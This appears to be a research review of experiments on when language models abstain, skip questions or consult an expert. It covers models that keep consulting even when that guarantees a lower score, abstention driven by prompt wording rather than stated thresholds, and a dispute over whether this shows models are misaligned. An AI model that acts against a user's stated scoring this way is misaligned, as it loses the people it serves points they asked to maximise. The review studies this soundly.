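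Kumaran followed up with a simpler design. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining in the prompt. Later it was shown its answer and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, stated confidence consistently predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Confidence taken from the model's probabilities predicted both about equally well.

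A threshold could also produce this result. If a model sends its answer whenever its stated confidence is high enough, stated confidence will predict the choice very well even if it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probabilities. The remainder was little better than chance at identifying right answers but still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. Four models that reason at length before answering showed the same gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness.

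Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. If so, finding that a model seeks help when it says it is unsure is partly circular, even if it gives the confidence rating first. The rating and the request for help would both reflect a reluctance to stand by the answer, which might come from doubt or from a guess about what the user would accept. Makham's finding that chatbots skipped the puzzles they ranked lowest for confidence is open to this objection. An experimenter who can't see a model's probabilities can repeat the question instead of asking for a confidence rating, as Guo and colleagues did.

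### Thresholds set by the user

In Phase 4 of the original experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a confidence threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and told it to choose the fifth option if it was less confident than that. The fifth option now meant seeking advice from an "oracle LLM". Phase 4 therefore tests when the model seeks help, although the model never received any advice and there was no penalty for asking.

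GPT-4o's requests for help depended about equally on the instruction and its own confidence, and hardly at all on difficulty. It also asked much too readily. At 80% confidence, it should have asked only when the threshold was above 80%, but it was already asking half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The researchers suggest that it treated errors as worse than unnecessary requests.

The prompt could explain this result more simply, without any dislike of mistakes. It describes an oracle that "knows perfectly all the correct answers" and invites the model to consult it. Asking carries no penalty, so a model trying only to maximize its score should ask whenever it is less than 100% confident. GPT-4o may have had to choose between following the user's threshold and using a more reliable way to get the right answer.

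The other models also gave mixed results. DeepSeek gave its confidence and the instructed threshold almost equal weight, as the instruction requires. Gemma, given GPT-4o's prompt, asked for help less than 5% of the time at every threshold below 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one under which Gemma always asked at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's Phase 4 results therefore describe its behavior under a prompt chosen because it produced requests.

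Phase 4 also shows why confidence has to be measured before the model is offered help. When the researchers used GPT-4o's confidence from Phase 1, abstention depended on both confidence and the threshold. When they used its confidence from Phase 4, the threshold appeared to make almost no difference, because the instruction had already changed the confidence reading. A researcher with only the Phase 4 measurement would have wrongly concluded that the threshold did not affect GPT-4o's abstention.

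### Why a rising slope is not enough

Even a perfect measure of doubt would not rule out politeness as the reason a model uses lifelines, because a model with that motive can also save them for the questions it is least sure about.

On a 20-question quiz, a model might be 5% confident on four questions, 30% confident on six and 70% confident on ten. If it skips whenever its confidence is below 25%, it skips the four questions at 5%, whether it has 5 lifelines or 10.

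A polite model with the same confidence might instead use 30% of its lifelines, starting with the hardest questions. It would skip three of the four questions at 5% confidence if given 10 lifelines, and all four plus two of the questions at 30% confidence if given 20.

| Lifelines offered | Skips with a 25% threshold | Skips when using 30% of the lifelines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | about 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 or 2 |
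| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 |

With 10 lifelines, both models skip only questions from the hardest group. A graph of skips against confidence would slope steeply for both, and the difference between three skips and four could easily be chance. In this example, only changing the number of lifelines distinguishes the models. The first stops at four skips however many lifelines it has, while the second skips more questions when it has more lifelines.

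The two models also differ when lifelines are scarce. When only three are available, the polite model uses about one, while the model with the threshold uses all three because four questions meet its threshold for help.

A generous offer could also raise the threshold, which would make the first model look like the second. An experimenter can check for this by choosing questions that fall into distinct groups by confidence and looking for a jump in skips. In the example, if 20 lifelines raised the threshold from 25% to 35%, the first model would skip all six questions at 30% as well as the four at 5%, so its skips would jump from four to ten. The polite model's skips would rise from three to six.

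Makham's reply that the chatbots skipped the hardest puzzles therefore isn't evidence against politeness. The chatbots reportedly skipped more often when they had more lifelines, which favours politeness over a fixed threshold, and two or three skips out of 10 is close to what the polite model does. They also reportedly never used all their lifelines. That would be further evidence against a threshold if Makham ever offered only one or two, but Makham hasn't said which numbers were tried.

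The four-phase experiment largely avoids this problem. The model saw each question on its own, with the fifth option always available, so it had no limited number of lifelines to ration and no other questions to compare. To abstain more often on questions whose answers it doubted, it had to respond to something about each question itself.

### What animals learn from hard trials

Psychologists have argued over a similar problem for decades, because they can't ask an animal how sure it is. In the usual opt-out test, an animal can attempt a problem for a large reward or decline it for a small, certain one. David Smith and colleagues gave monkeys tasks such as judging the length of a line, and let them decline any trial. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* recounts that monkeys in such studies decline the trials they are most likely to get wrong. Robert Hampton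 tested memory. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, his macaques had to recognise a picture they had seen earlier, and they declined more often after a long delay.

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that the animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use the opt-out well, which gives them plenty of time to learn which trials usually earn a reward. Using it well therefore doesn't necessarily show that they know when they are unsure.

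Suppose a monkey earns two food pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong answer, and one for declining the test. If it gets 95% of tests right after a short delay and 40% after a long one, attempting a test earns an average of 1.9 pellets after the short delay but only 0.8 after the long one. After enough trials, the monkey can learn to attempt the test after a short delay and decline it after a long one. It only needs to notice the length of the delay and what usually follows, so it will decline harder tests more often even if it has no sense of uncertainty.

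This monkey can't pick out the long-delay tests it happens to remember. To check whether a monkey can, researchers can force it to take some tests and let it choose on others. If it declines half the long-delay tests according to the delay alone, it will still be right about 40% of the time on the ones it accepts, but if it declines the ones it has forgotten, it will do better on accepted tests than on forced ones.

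Researchers can also move the animal to a task where it has had no chance to learn which trials earn rewards. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* combined this method with forced tests on a third of trials. Before the main experiment, the monkeys had to show a 30% difference in how often they declined the easiest and hardest trials of another task. Because the researchers required this difference, only the monkeys' behavior in the new task could count as evidence.

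Even when an option is first offered during the test, learning may still explain why animals choose it. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, an experimenter shuffled two cups, and birds could either look for the food hidden under one of them or choose a third cup with less desirable food. The third cup first appeared as an alternative during the test, and three of the seven birds chose it more often than chance would predict on difficult trials. But the difficult trials had several shuffles and the easy ones had one, so a bird could have learned during training that a lot of shuffling usually means no treat.

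Hesitation in apes offers a rare example of doubt that doesn't rise steadily with difficulty. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes work by Suda and Call in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans responded quickly to very easy problems and to very hard ones, which they nearly always got wrong, but hesitated on the problems in between. If hesitation is a sign of doubt, the apes' doubt was greatest at medium difficulty.

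A chatbot can't learn which questions to skip from a quiz that gives no feedback, but it may have learned this during training. Preference training could reward "I don't know" in reply to obscure questions and penalise it in reply to ordinary ones, and the chatbot would then skip obscure questions in any quiz. Comparing questions of equal difficulty helps control for this, as comparing tests with equal delays does in monkey studies. It therefore matters that GPT-4o's confidence still predicted abstention when the regression included difficulty.

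Because the options compete, a model's abstentions could also track its confidence without the model judging that confidence. If the cautious prompt gave the fifth option a fixed probability of 40%, for example, the model would choose it whenever no real answer reached 40%. Kumaran and colleagues found that the ranking of the four real answers changed more on questions where the model abstained, and took this as a sign that it was reassessing them. But when a model has low confidence, its top answers are often close in probability, so almost any change to the prompt could reorder them.

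### A team game for chatbots

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the animal tests for chatbots. In the Delegate Game, a model first saw how a teammate had done on other questions. It could then answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, and was told to maximise the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already tested the model alone on the game's questions, which gave a separate measure of its doubt.

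Most models delegated more of the questions they had found hard, even after Ackerman controlled for topic, length and other outward signs of difficulty. They also did this when they chose only whether to answer or delegate, with no answers competing with that choice, so the shortcut can't fully explain the pattern. But the effect was weak. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the link between getting a question wrong alone and delegating it never exceeded 0.3. The strongest link rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared delegation with the spread of the model's probabilities instead of its mistakes.

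Outward signs of difficulty often predicted delegation as well as the model's own doubt did, or better. Ackerman counted among these signs the models' guesses at what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Some signs were misleading. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever delegated well enough for its team to outperform either member alone.

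This need not conflict with the four-phase experiment, where difficulty had little effect on GPT-4o, because the two studies measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o was right. Ackerman's measures are closer to how hard a question looks, and a question can look hard to a model that usually gets it right. An experiment on help-seeking needs to control for both.

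The game's results also make it hard to see a 77% threshold as a fixed trait of GPT-4o. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, on two sets of questions in two formats. The models had a teammate to rely on and a team score to maximise. In all but one of the tests, they sought too little help, leaning towards answering when they should have delegated.

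## Does the model still ask when asking must lower its score?

Once experimenters know that a model asks for help when it is in doubt, they can test how much of its score it will give up to get that help. They state a scoring rule that deducts points for asking, then raise the deduction until a model trying to maximize its score would stop. If the model still asks, something other than the stated score is affecting its choices.

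### Expected and guaranteed losses

In most tests of this kind, asking lowers the score only on average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and asking an expert who is right 80% of the time deducts 0.1 points. Asking then earns 0.7 points on average, so a model should answer alone whenever its chance of being right is above 70%. If a model asks when its measured confidence is 75%, it seems to give up 0.05 points. But if that measurement is 6 percentage points too high, the real chance is 69% and asking was the better choice. Researchers can only estimate the real chance, so they can't be sure that asking was a mistake.

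A guaranteed loss doesn't depend on that number. You and colleagues awarded one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, whoever supplied it, and took the charge for asking even when the expert was wrong. With a charge of 1.5 points, the possible scores are:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 1 | 0 |
| Asking the expert | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The worst result of answering alone is half a point better than the best result of asking, so a model should answer alone even if it is certain its answer is wrong. Neither poor calibration nor a suspicion that the expert is better than advertised would justify asking. The same is true whenever the penalty for asking is more than one point.

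Far more points are also at stake than in the lifeline quiz. Asking an expert who is right 80% of the time, with a 1.5-point deduction for asking, scores 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 points on average, while a blind guess among four options scores 0.25. Asking therefore loses at least 0.95 points on average, compared with perhaps 0.02 for skipping a nearly hopeless puzzle. A slight preference can't explain frequent asking when it loses this many points.

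A deduction of 0.8 points for asking is an intermediate case. Even an expert who is right 95% of the time then earns the model only 0.15 points on average, less than a blind guess, so asking lowers the expected score however confident the model is. Asking can still raise the score on a particular question, because a right answer from the expert earns 0.2 points and a wrong answer given alone earns none.

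### Seven models and 54 sets of terms

You et al. tested seven models with public weights: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the older Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. They gave each model the same 2,291 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The model could reply with 1 to 4 to answer, or with 5 to consult the expert.

The expert's stated accuracy was 60%, 80% or 95%. The fixed fee was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, and a separate charge for waiting was 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 or 1.5 points. The prompts for the 54 combinations differed only in these numbers.

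The researchers measured each model's confidence with a separate prompt that mentioned neither an expert nor any charges, and calibrated that confidence on 1,000 other questions. A model maximises its score by asking when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the two charges. The researchers used this rule to calculate how often each model should have asked under each set of terms. The table compares this baseline with how often the seven models asked.

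| Measure | Baseline | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in asking when the waiting charge rises from 0 to 0.1 | −10.1 to −15.6 percentage points | −0.6 to +14.4 |
| Change in asking when a free expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% | +42.0 to +72.4 percentage points | −4.3 to +5.6 |
| Asking at a waiting charge of 0.8 | 0% | 20.3% to 96.2% |
| Asking at a waiting charge of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

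At the highest waiting penalty, the model that asked least still consulted the expert on a fifth of trials, and the model that asked most did so on nearly all of them. Six of the seven models asked more often with a 1.5-point penalty than with none, by 3.7 to 15.1 percentage points. The seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, asked less often, by 0.6 percentage points.

Most of the increase in asking came with the first small penalty for waiting. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 points increased asking by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points in Gemma and three of the Qwen3 models. Larger penalties had little further effect. Gemma asked on 62.0% of trials when the penalty was 0.1 points and on 56.0% when it was 1.5.

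All seven models asked more when they were less confident. With no waiting charge, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of their least confident tenth of questions and on 0.0% to 52.0% of their most confident tenth. But a charge could make a model less selective. With a charge of 0.1 points, Qwen3-32B consulted the expert on 83.9% of its most confident tenth. The baseline for that tenth was below 5% for every model.

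You and colleagues kept only models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when an 80% expert was free. This excluded any model that rarely asks for help, so the fact that all seven asked at a loss is limited evidence of how common the behaviour is. Their wider run, which is better evidence, covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with an 80% expert and no fixed fee. At a charge of 1.5 points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the asking rate was above 5% in 28 of the models and above 50% in 16. Some of the other 18 may also ask occasionally, since a model tested on only 100 questions had to ask on about 12 of them for the lower end to exceed 5%. The 46 models aren't a random sample and didn't all reply in the same format, but asking at a guaranteed loss is evidently common without being universal.

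### What the two explanations can fit

An error-avoider adds a hidden penalty of *L* points to each of its own mistakes. If it doesn't count the expert's mistakes, it will ask at a guaranteed loss when *L* is large enough. With an 80% expert and a charge of 1.5 points, it asks at confidence *p* only if

*L* > (*p* + 0.7)/(1 − *p*).

*L* must be above 2.4 points at 50% confidence and above 16 at 90%. A model that asks on 94.1% of trials probably asks on many questions it is fairly sure about, so its penalty would have to be very large. GPT-4o's abstentions implied a penalty of between one and a bit over three points, even under a prompt urging caution.

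A penalty of 16 points would also explain why the expert's accuracy barely mattered. Raising the accuracy from 60% to 95% would move the error-avoider's threshold by 0.35/17, or about 2 percentage points. Raising the charge from 0 to 1.5 points would lower the threshold by only about 9 percentage points. A model that strongly avoids uncertainty could therefore respond very little to either the expert's accuracy or the charge.

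A pleaser, which adds a fixed value *g* to taking the offer, fits much less well. At the highest waiting charge, the best expert on offer is right 95% of the time and has no fixed fee, which makes asking worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 points. A blind guess is worth 0.25, so a pleaser that still asks must have a *g* above 0.8. When an 80% expert is free, that pleaser must ask whenever its confidence is below 160%, which means it always asks. No model in the main experiment always asked when offered a free 80% expert, because You and colleagues had excluded any that asked on more than 95% of trials, so no single value of *g* can fit any of the seven models.

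Neither rule can explain why asking rises when help stops being free. The charge lowers the value of asking under both, so asking should fall or, if *L* or *g* is huge, stay about the same. A habit of using whatever is offered can't explain the rise either, because it predicts no change. With more than 2,000 questions and nine combinations of accuracy and fee at each waiting charge, a rise of 12 points or more is far too big to be chance.

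The prompt stated the expert's accuracy, but the models hardly reacted to it. Four of the seven asked slightly less when a free expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. This makes it harder to defend either explanation by supposing that the models took a price as a sign of quality, as people sometimes do. It would be odd for them to infer quality from the price while mostly ignoring the accuracy they were given.

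You and colleagues also changed the terms of asking while keeping its average value the same. They gave three of the models 512 multiple-choice science questions and, starting from free help, raised the expert's accuracy and the charge by the same amount. Qwen3-4B asked 7.6 percentage points more often. A model that avoids errors, counting the expert's as well as its own, would do this, but for Qwen3-4B the charge is a likelier cause. On the same set of science questions, adding only a 0.1-point charge made it ask 5.0 percentage points more often, and in the main experiment it asked slightly less when a free expert was more accurate. Replacing a waiting charge with a fixed fee of the same size also changed how often some models asked, which no version of the two rules predicts.

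### How a price could encourage asking

The wording of an offer can affect abstention, and some control experiments suggest that it affects consultation too. In one, asking never lowered the score. When the researchers added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, five of the seven models asked more often, by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points. A wait of zero seconds gives a model no reason to ask, so the extra sentence may have just drawn attention to the expert.

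That can't fully explain the rise in the main experiment, where the prompt mentioned the charge even when it was zero. Changing the charge from 0 to 0.1 was enough to produce the rise. Perhaps a nonzero charge draws attention to the expert in the same way, but You and colleagues did not test this separately.

They used activation patching to test whether the models register the penalty for asking at all. They ran a model on the same question under two sets of scoring terms, copied the internal activity at one point in the network from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's preference shifted as it would have if they had changed the prompt. To rule out the effect of disturbing the network in general, they subtracted the effect of random changes of the same size.

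Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B both asked more often when a small charge appeared in this task. Copying the activity at the position of the number stating the charge reproduced this effect, so the number does influence their choice, but in the wrong direction. Of the 36 comparisons across three models, 18 gave significant shifts in the predicted direction both ways. The method shows where the effect of a charge passes through the network, but not what the activity there represents. It could be a dislike of waiting, a signal that consultation is the topic, or something with no everyday name.

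Models also respond oddly to costs in very different tasks. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let seven models decide when to use a web search or a calculator. Telling the models about costs had uneven effects and sometimes made their choices worse.

### Can the models work out which choice is better?

The most serious alternative to both explanations is that the models fail to compare expected scores. You et al. tested this with their number-only task, in which the prompt gives the model's chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting. They weighted the results so that always answering or always consulting would score 50%. Against that baseline, the models' scores of 58.5% to 69.0% look poor.

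The models could do the simpler parts. All of them identified the charge correctly at least 97.4% of the time and chose the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. They were less reliable at identifying their own stated chance of being right, and one model did so only 53.7% of the time. When the prompt supplied both expected scores and the models only had to pick the larger, they chose correctly between 83.4% and 99.7% of the time. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in subtracting the charge from the expert's accuracy and comparing the result with the model's chance of being right.

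*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found no such difficulty when the numbers made the worse option obvious. It asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, all 12 got a perfect score for favouring it. They included Qwen3-14B, one of the seven models that consulted the expert at a guaranteed loss. Having to give such a short reply therefore doesn't stop this model from rejecting a plainly worse option, but comparing the portfolios requires no calculation, unlike deciding whether to consult the expert.

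The number task is also evidence against a strong attachment to asking for its own sake. A pleaser with a *g* above 0.8 should keep choosing consultation even when shown that consultation scores 0.1 and answering scores 0.6. Four of the seven models chose the higher score more than 90% of the time, even allowing for sampling error. Still, either motive might be weaker here than in the quiz, because there is no question to get wrong and less of a sense that a user is waiting for an answer.

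In one control, the prompt gave the expected score for consulting, but this did not help much. Introducing a charge of 0.1 points still raised asking in all seven models, by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points, and only Qwen3-14B asked less as the charge rose further. It is therefore hard to attribute the results to a misunderstanding of the charge, such as thinking that it applied only when the expert was wrong, because the stated score, such as −0.7 points, already included the charge. The models still had to work out that none of their own answers could score below zero.

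In the science quiz, the researchers also gave the models both numbers, the model's confidence and the expected score for consulting. Under the original wording, this lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by between 5.6 and 35.6 percentage points, while unrelated text of the same length had much less effect. The baseline uses confidence measured without any scoring information, so if scoring information makes a model less accurate, asking may sometimes be more sensible than the baseline suggests. This problem doesn't affect the case where asking guarantees a loss, because even a model that got everything wrong would score higher by answering.

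Failure to compare scores is a good explanation of why raising the penalty for asking from 0.1 to 1.5 points changes so little. It doesn't explain why introducing the penalty increases asking, or why a model asks in the first place. A model that can't take the penalty into account must decide on some other basis, and in this experiment the decision apparently depends partly on how unsure it is. Preference training could have created a habit of asking when unsure by punishing mistakes, which would be a crude form of uncertainty avoidance. The model could equally have learned to ask when unsure because doing so is usually a good idea.

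### How much depends on the format

In the main experiment, consultation was always option 5, so the results could reflect the same shortcut that could have produced doubt-driven abstention in the four-phase experiment. If the digit 5 had a fixed probability whatever the terms, a model would ask more when it was less confident, ask just as often whatever the penalty or the expert's accuracy, and keep asking even when that was certain to lower its score. This matches much of what the seven models did, except that they asked more when a penalty for asking was introduced.

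Models can be strongly biased toward particular labels. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating the two labels equally. The models still rejected worse portfolios, but this bias could determine the choice when a model can't easily distinguish the options.

You et al. rotated the labels in the science quiz so that consulting the expert was no longer always option 5. With an expert who was 80% accurate and a charge of 1.5 points for asking, Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3% of questions, Gemma on 12.3% and SmolLM3-3B on 6.9%. Gemma had asked on 56.0% of trials at that charge in the main experiment. The rotated labels could explain the drop, but the questions were also different, and the 56.0% figure averages over several levels of accuracy and fees.

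Another experiment had no numbered options. Eight small and medium-sized models answered 2,000 trivia questions in their own words or called a tool that returned an answer from Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. Five of them still called the tool on more than 5% of questions when doing so lost at least half a point, so a bias toward the digit 5 cannot fully explain why models ask at a guaranteed loss. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini called the tool on 72.0% of questions and Gemma on 90.3%.

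But Gemma's rate of asking for help at a charge of 1.5 points has ranged from 12.3% to 90.3%, depending on the questions and how it had to reply. If the behaviour came from a hidden penalty for mistakes or a wish to use what is on offer, the rate should be much the same from one quiz to the next. Phi-4-mini's choices were just as hard to reconcile with a stable preference. In a version where the prompt gave the expected delay as a server status and charged 0.01 points per second, it asked for help on 68.6% of questions at first, on 29.7% when the delay was 20 seconds, and on 70.8% when the delay was 150 seconds and asking guaranteed a loss.

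### Reasoning before choosing

You et al. switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its working before it replies, and in the main experiment they read the decision from the first character of the response. The seven models had difficulty calculating and comparing two expected scores without any working. They were also small by current standards. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and the two largest ran in compressed form.

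Evidence from another task suggests that reasoning would help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that acting on a wrong prediction carried four times the penalty of passing the decision to a human, so a model should pass it on when the prediction was less than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often two models made the choice with the lower expected penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
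|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the cost improved its decisions only when it could also reason, and reasoning didn't help without a stated cost. After the researchers trained it on worked examples that calculated the expected cost step by step, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. These tests are small, with 50 scenarios for each dataset and condition when reasoning was on, and none of them made asking certain to lower the score. They suggest that much of the indifference to cost in You and colleagues' experiment arose because the model couldn't reason before answering. If so, the indifference should largely disappear when a model can reason. If the model strongly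 avoids uncertainty, some of it should remain.

Penalties and reasoning can change how much a model asks for help without making it ask at the right times. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that searched with a tool that sometimes stopped working. The models identified useless results almost every time but usually went on searching. The researchers then deducted 0.05 points per search, against one point for a correct answer. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still kept going until they had nearly run out of steps, and they did no better than when they were told only how many steps they had. Qwen3-32B responded to some extent. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly, answering almost every question once it was told of the penalty, whether or not its searches had been useful. In other tests, a reasoning mode could also make models stop early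 regardless of what they had found.

### What training and outside control reveal

You et al. also trained three of the models to make better choices. They measured regret, the average number of points a model loses per question by not taking the better option. Training with three methods lowered regret from 0.100–0.129 points to 0.016–0.041, a reduction of 59% to 87%.

One control casts doubt on whether the models learned to weigh the penalty for asking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with the terms shuffled, so that the stated penalties were unrelated to the choices it was learning to make. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% for their main method. The model could therefore achieve more than half of the improvement without learning anything about penalties, probably just by changing how often it asked. When the researchers penalized answering without help instead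 of asking, the control's regret rose, as one would expect if it had learned a habit that it applied regardless of the penalty.

Training also made the models less consistent. You et al. showed them groups of three different terms under which asking was worth the same. Before training, the models made the same choice under all three in 90% to 95% of groups. Afterwards, they did so in 69% to 89%. A model that always asks is perfectly consistent, so some inconsistency is expected once it begins to react to the terms. But the inconsistency shows that the trained models were still reacting to the individual numbers rather than to their combined value.

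A simpler fix was to let a rule decide instead of the model. In the trivia experiment, the researchers kept the model's and the expert's answers fixed and used the score-maximising rule to choose between them. This earned between 0.180 and 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule did just as well when it used each model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence on each question. The models would therefore have gained nearly as much from knowing roughly how accurate they were and taking the penalty for asking into account, so they weren't losing these points because they misjudged which questions they would get wrong.

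### Can losing points be an attempt to please?

Mackam's post *LLMs are already misaligned*, which began the dispute, rejected eagerness to please as an explanation because a model that gives up points isn't being helpful. That argument is stronger here than it was for the lifeline quiz, where a skip lost almost no points. A model that gives up 1.5 points for an answer worth at most one lowers the user's stated score every time.

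Even so, the argument assumes that the model knows it is losing points. A model that often picks the worse option in the number-only task may not know this. It could consult the expert because it expects the user to appreciate a reliable answer, without noticing that asking loses more points than it gains.

The argument also assumes that the model takes the score to be what the user wants. A control added an instruction to maximise the expected score to the scoring rules in the main prompt. With that instruction, Gemma still asked 12.0 percentage points more often with a small penalty for asking than with none, then 9.8 points less often as the penalty rose to 1.5. The later fall is what we would expect if the instruction made the score matter more, but it doesn't show what else was influencing Gemma's decision to ask.

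A model that asks in order to please the user could produce even the strangest result if *g* were allowed to vary. Perhaps a user who mentions a price seems keener for the model to consult the expert, so *g* rises when help stops being free. But uncertainty avoidance could explain the result in a similar way, since a price might make the question seem more serious and mistakes seem worse. Both accounts add a new assumption to fit a result that neither explanation predicted.

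The models lost points by asking for help, so they weren't successfully maximising their score. This doesn't help us decide between eagerness to please and uncertainty avoidance, since both were proposed to explain why a model would give up points. You et al. varied the number of points deducted for help, the quality of the help and how they described it, but never what the user seemed to want.

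## Does the wording of the offer produce the behaviour?

Whenever models sought help in these experiments, the prompt had told them that they could. That alone may have prompted the requests, because naming an option makes a model likely to choose it, regardless of how uncertain it is or what it thinks the user wants. You et al. found that even telling models the expert would reply in zero seconds made most of them ask for help more often.

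To test this, an experimenter can leave the option to skip unmentioned, mention it without saying when to use it, forbid it, or reword it. If the model skips because of doubt or the user's wishes, it should skip about as often under two differently worded prompts that give the same permission and scoring.

### Why models should guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, and about 70 if it guesses, because about 10 of the guesses will be right and 30 wrong. Developers who want high scores will therefore tend to favour models that guess.

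Makham's quiz used the same grading. A chatbot shaped by such tests should have attempted every puzzle, as the chatbots did without lifelines, so it is surprising that offering a worthless skip changed anything. This may be because ordinary test questions rarely mention skipping. A model could learn to guess when the prompt doesn't mention skipping, and learn from other training examples to say "I don't know" when it does.

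Kalai and colleagues proposed putting a confidence threshold in the prompt. A later version of the proposal gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for abstaining. If a model's confidence is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p*, so it should answer only when *p* is above *t*. If abstaining scores 0.75, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

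### Adding "I abstain"

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow this rule or merely react to the mention of abstaining. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) from four openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon varied the prompt wording on 500 short factual questions, sometimes adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

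| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Question only | 4% |
| 75% rule, plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| 75% rule reworded as "only answer if" more than 75% sure, "otherwise, abstain" | 10% |
| 75% rule in its original wording | 20% |
| 75% rule stated as a 3-point penalty for mistakes | 24% |
| 75% rule reworded so that "I don't know" earns 0.75 points | 35% |
| "I abstain" line, no rule | 54% |
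| Permission to say "I don't know", no rule | 55% |
| 75% rule in its original wording, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The five prompts that state the 75% rule without the "I abstain" line all imply the same threshold, yet average abstention ranges from 9% to 35%. The differences within a single model can be much larger. The final version of OLMo 3 answered 92.8% of questions under the "only answer if" wording and 2.4% under the wording that gave "I don't know" 0.75 points. Neither a fixed dislike of mistakes nor a fixed wish to accept the offer can explain that difference.

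The "I abstain" line names a reply and also restricts the form of the answer, so Moon can't fully separate the two effects. But asking for a short reply lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know" raised it without restricting the form. The abstentions are therefore more likely to come from naming the reply than from restricting the form.

Forbidding abstention nearly eliminated it. OLMo 3 abstained on only 28 of 3,000 other trivia questions when the prompt told it never to abstain and to guess if unsure, although another 432 replies hit the length limit.

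### The threshold barely matters

Abstaining on most questions was sensible under the 75% rule, because the checkpoints were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer. A jump from 20% to 91% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model gave up too easily. Moon estimated how often the checkpoints should have abstained by asking each model whether its own answer was true and calibrating its confidence on the same questions.

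| Stated threshold | Abstention suggested by calibrated confidence | Rule alone | Rule plus "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 83% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 96% | 19% | 92% |

With the extra line, the checkpoints abstained at close to the right rate when the threshold was 75% or 90%, but they abstained just as often at 50%, where they should have answered almost half the questions. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered their abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise it.

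Abstention at 93% had little room to rise, which could hide some response to the threshold. But four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention also rose little, by at most 3.4 points.

Even so, the models didn't abstain at random. With the extra line, they answered only 7% to 9% of questions but got more than 80% of those right, compared with 47% when forced to answer every question. The wording largely determined how many questions they answered, but their uncertainty still affected which ones. Selective skipping therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is avoiding uncertainty, because a model can be selective even when the wording has produced most of its skips.

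The strongest models may behave differently. In figures that Moon quotes from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 abstained more as the threshold rose. However, at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

### Checking whether decisions fit any threshold

A model might follow the rule but have badly calibrated confidence, so Moon also used a check that doesn't require knowing the model's confidence. A model that is 70% sure of an answer should give it at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75% or 90%. However sure it is, a model should never abstain at a low threshold and then answer the same question at a higher one.

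With the rule alone, the checkpoints did this on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and the final OLMo 3 did it on 40.1%. Their decisions therefore don't fit the rule with any fixed level of confidence. Moon can't rule out that the threshold changed the confidence itself, for instance if a demand to be 99% sure made the model reconsider its answer.

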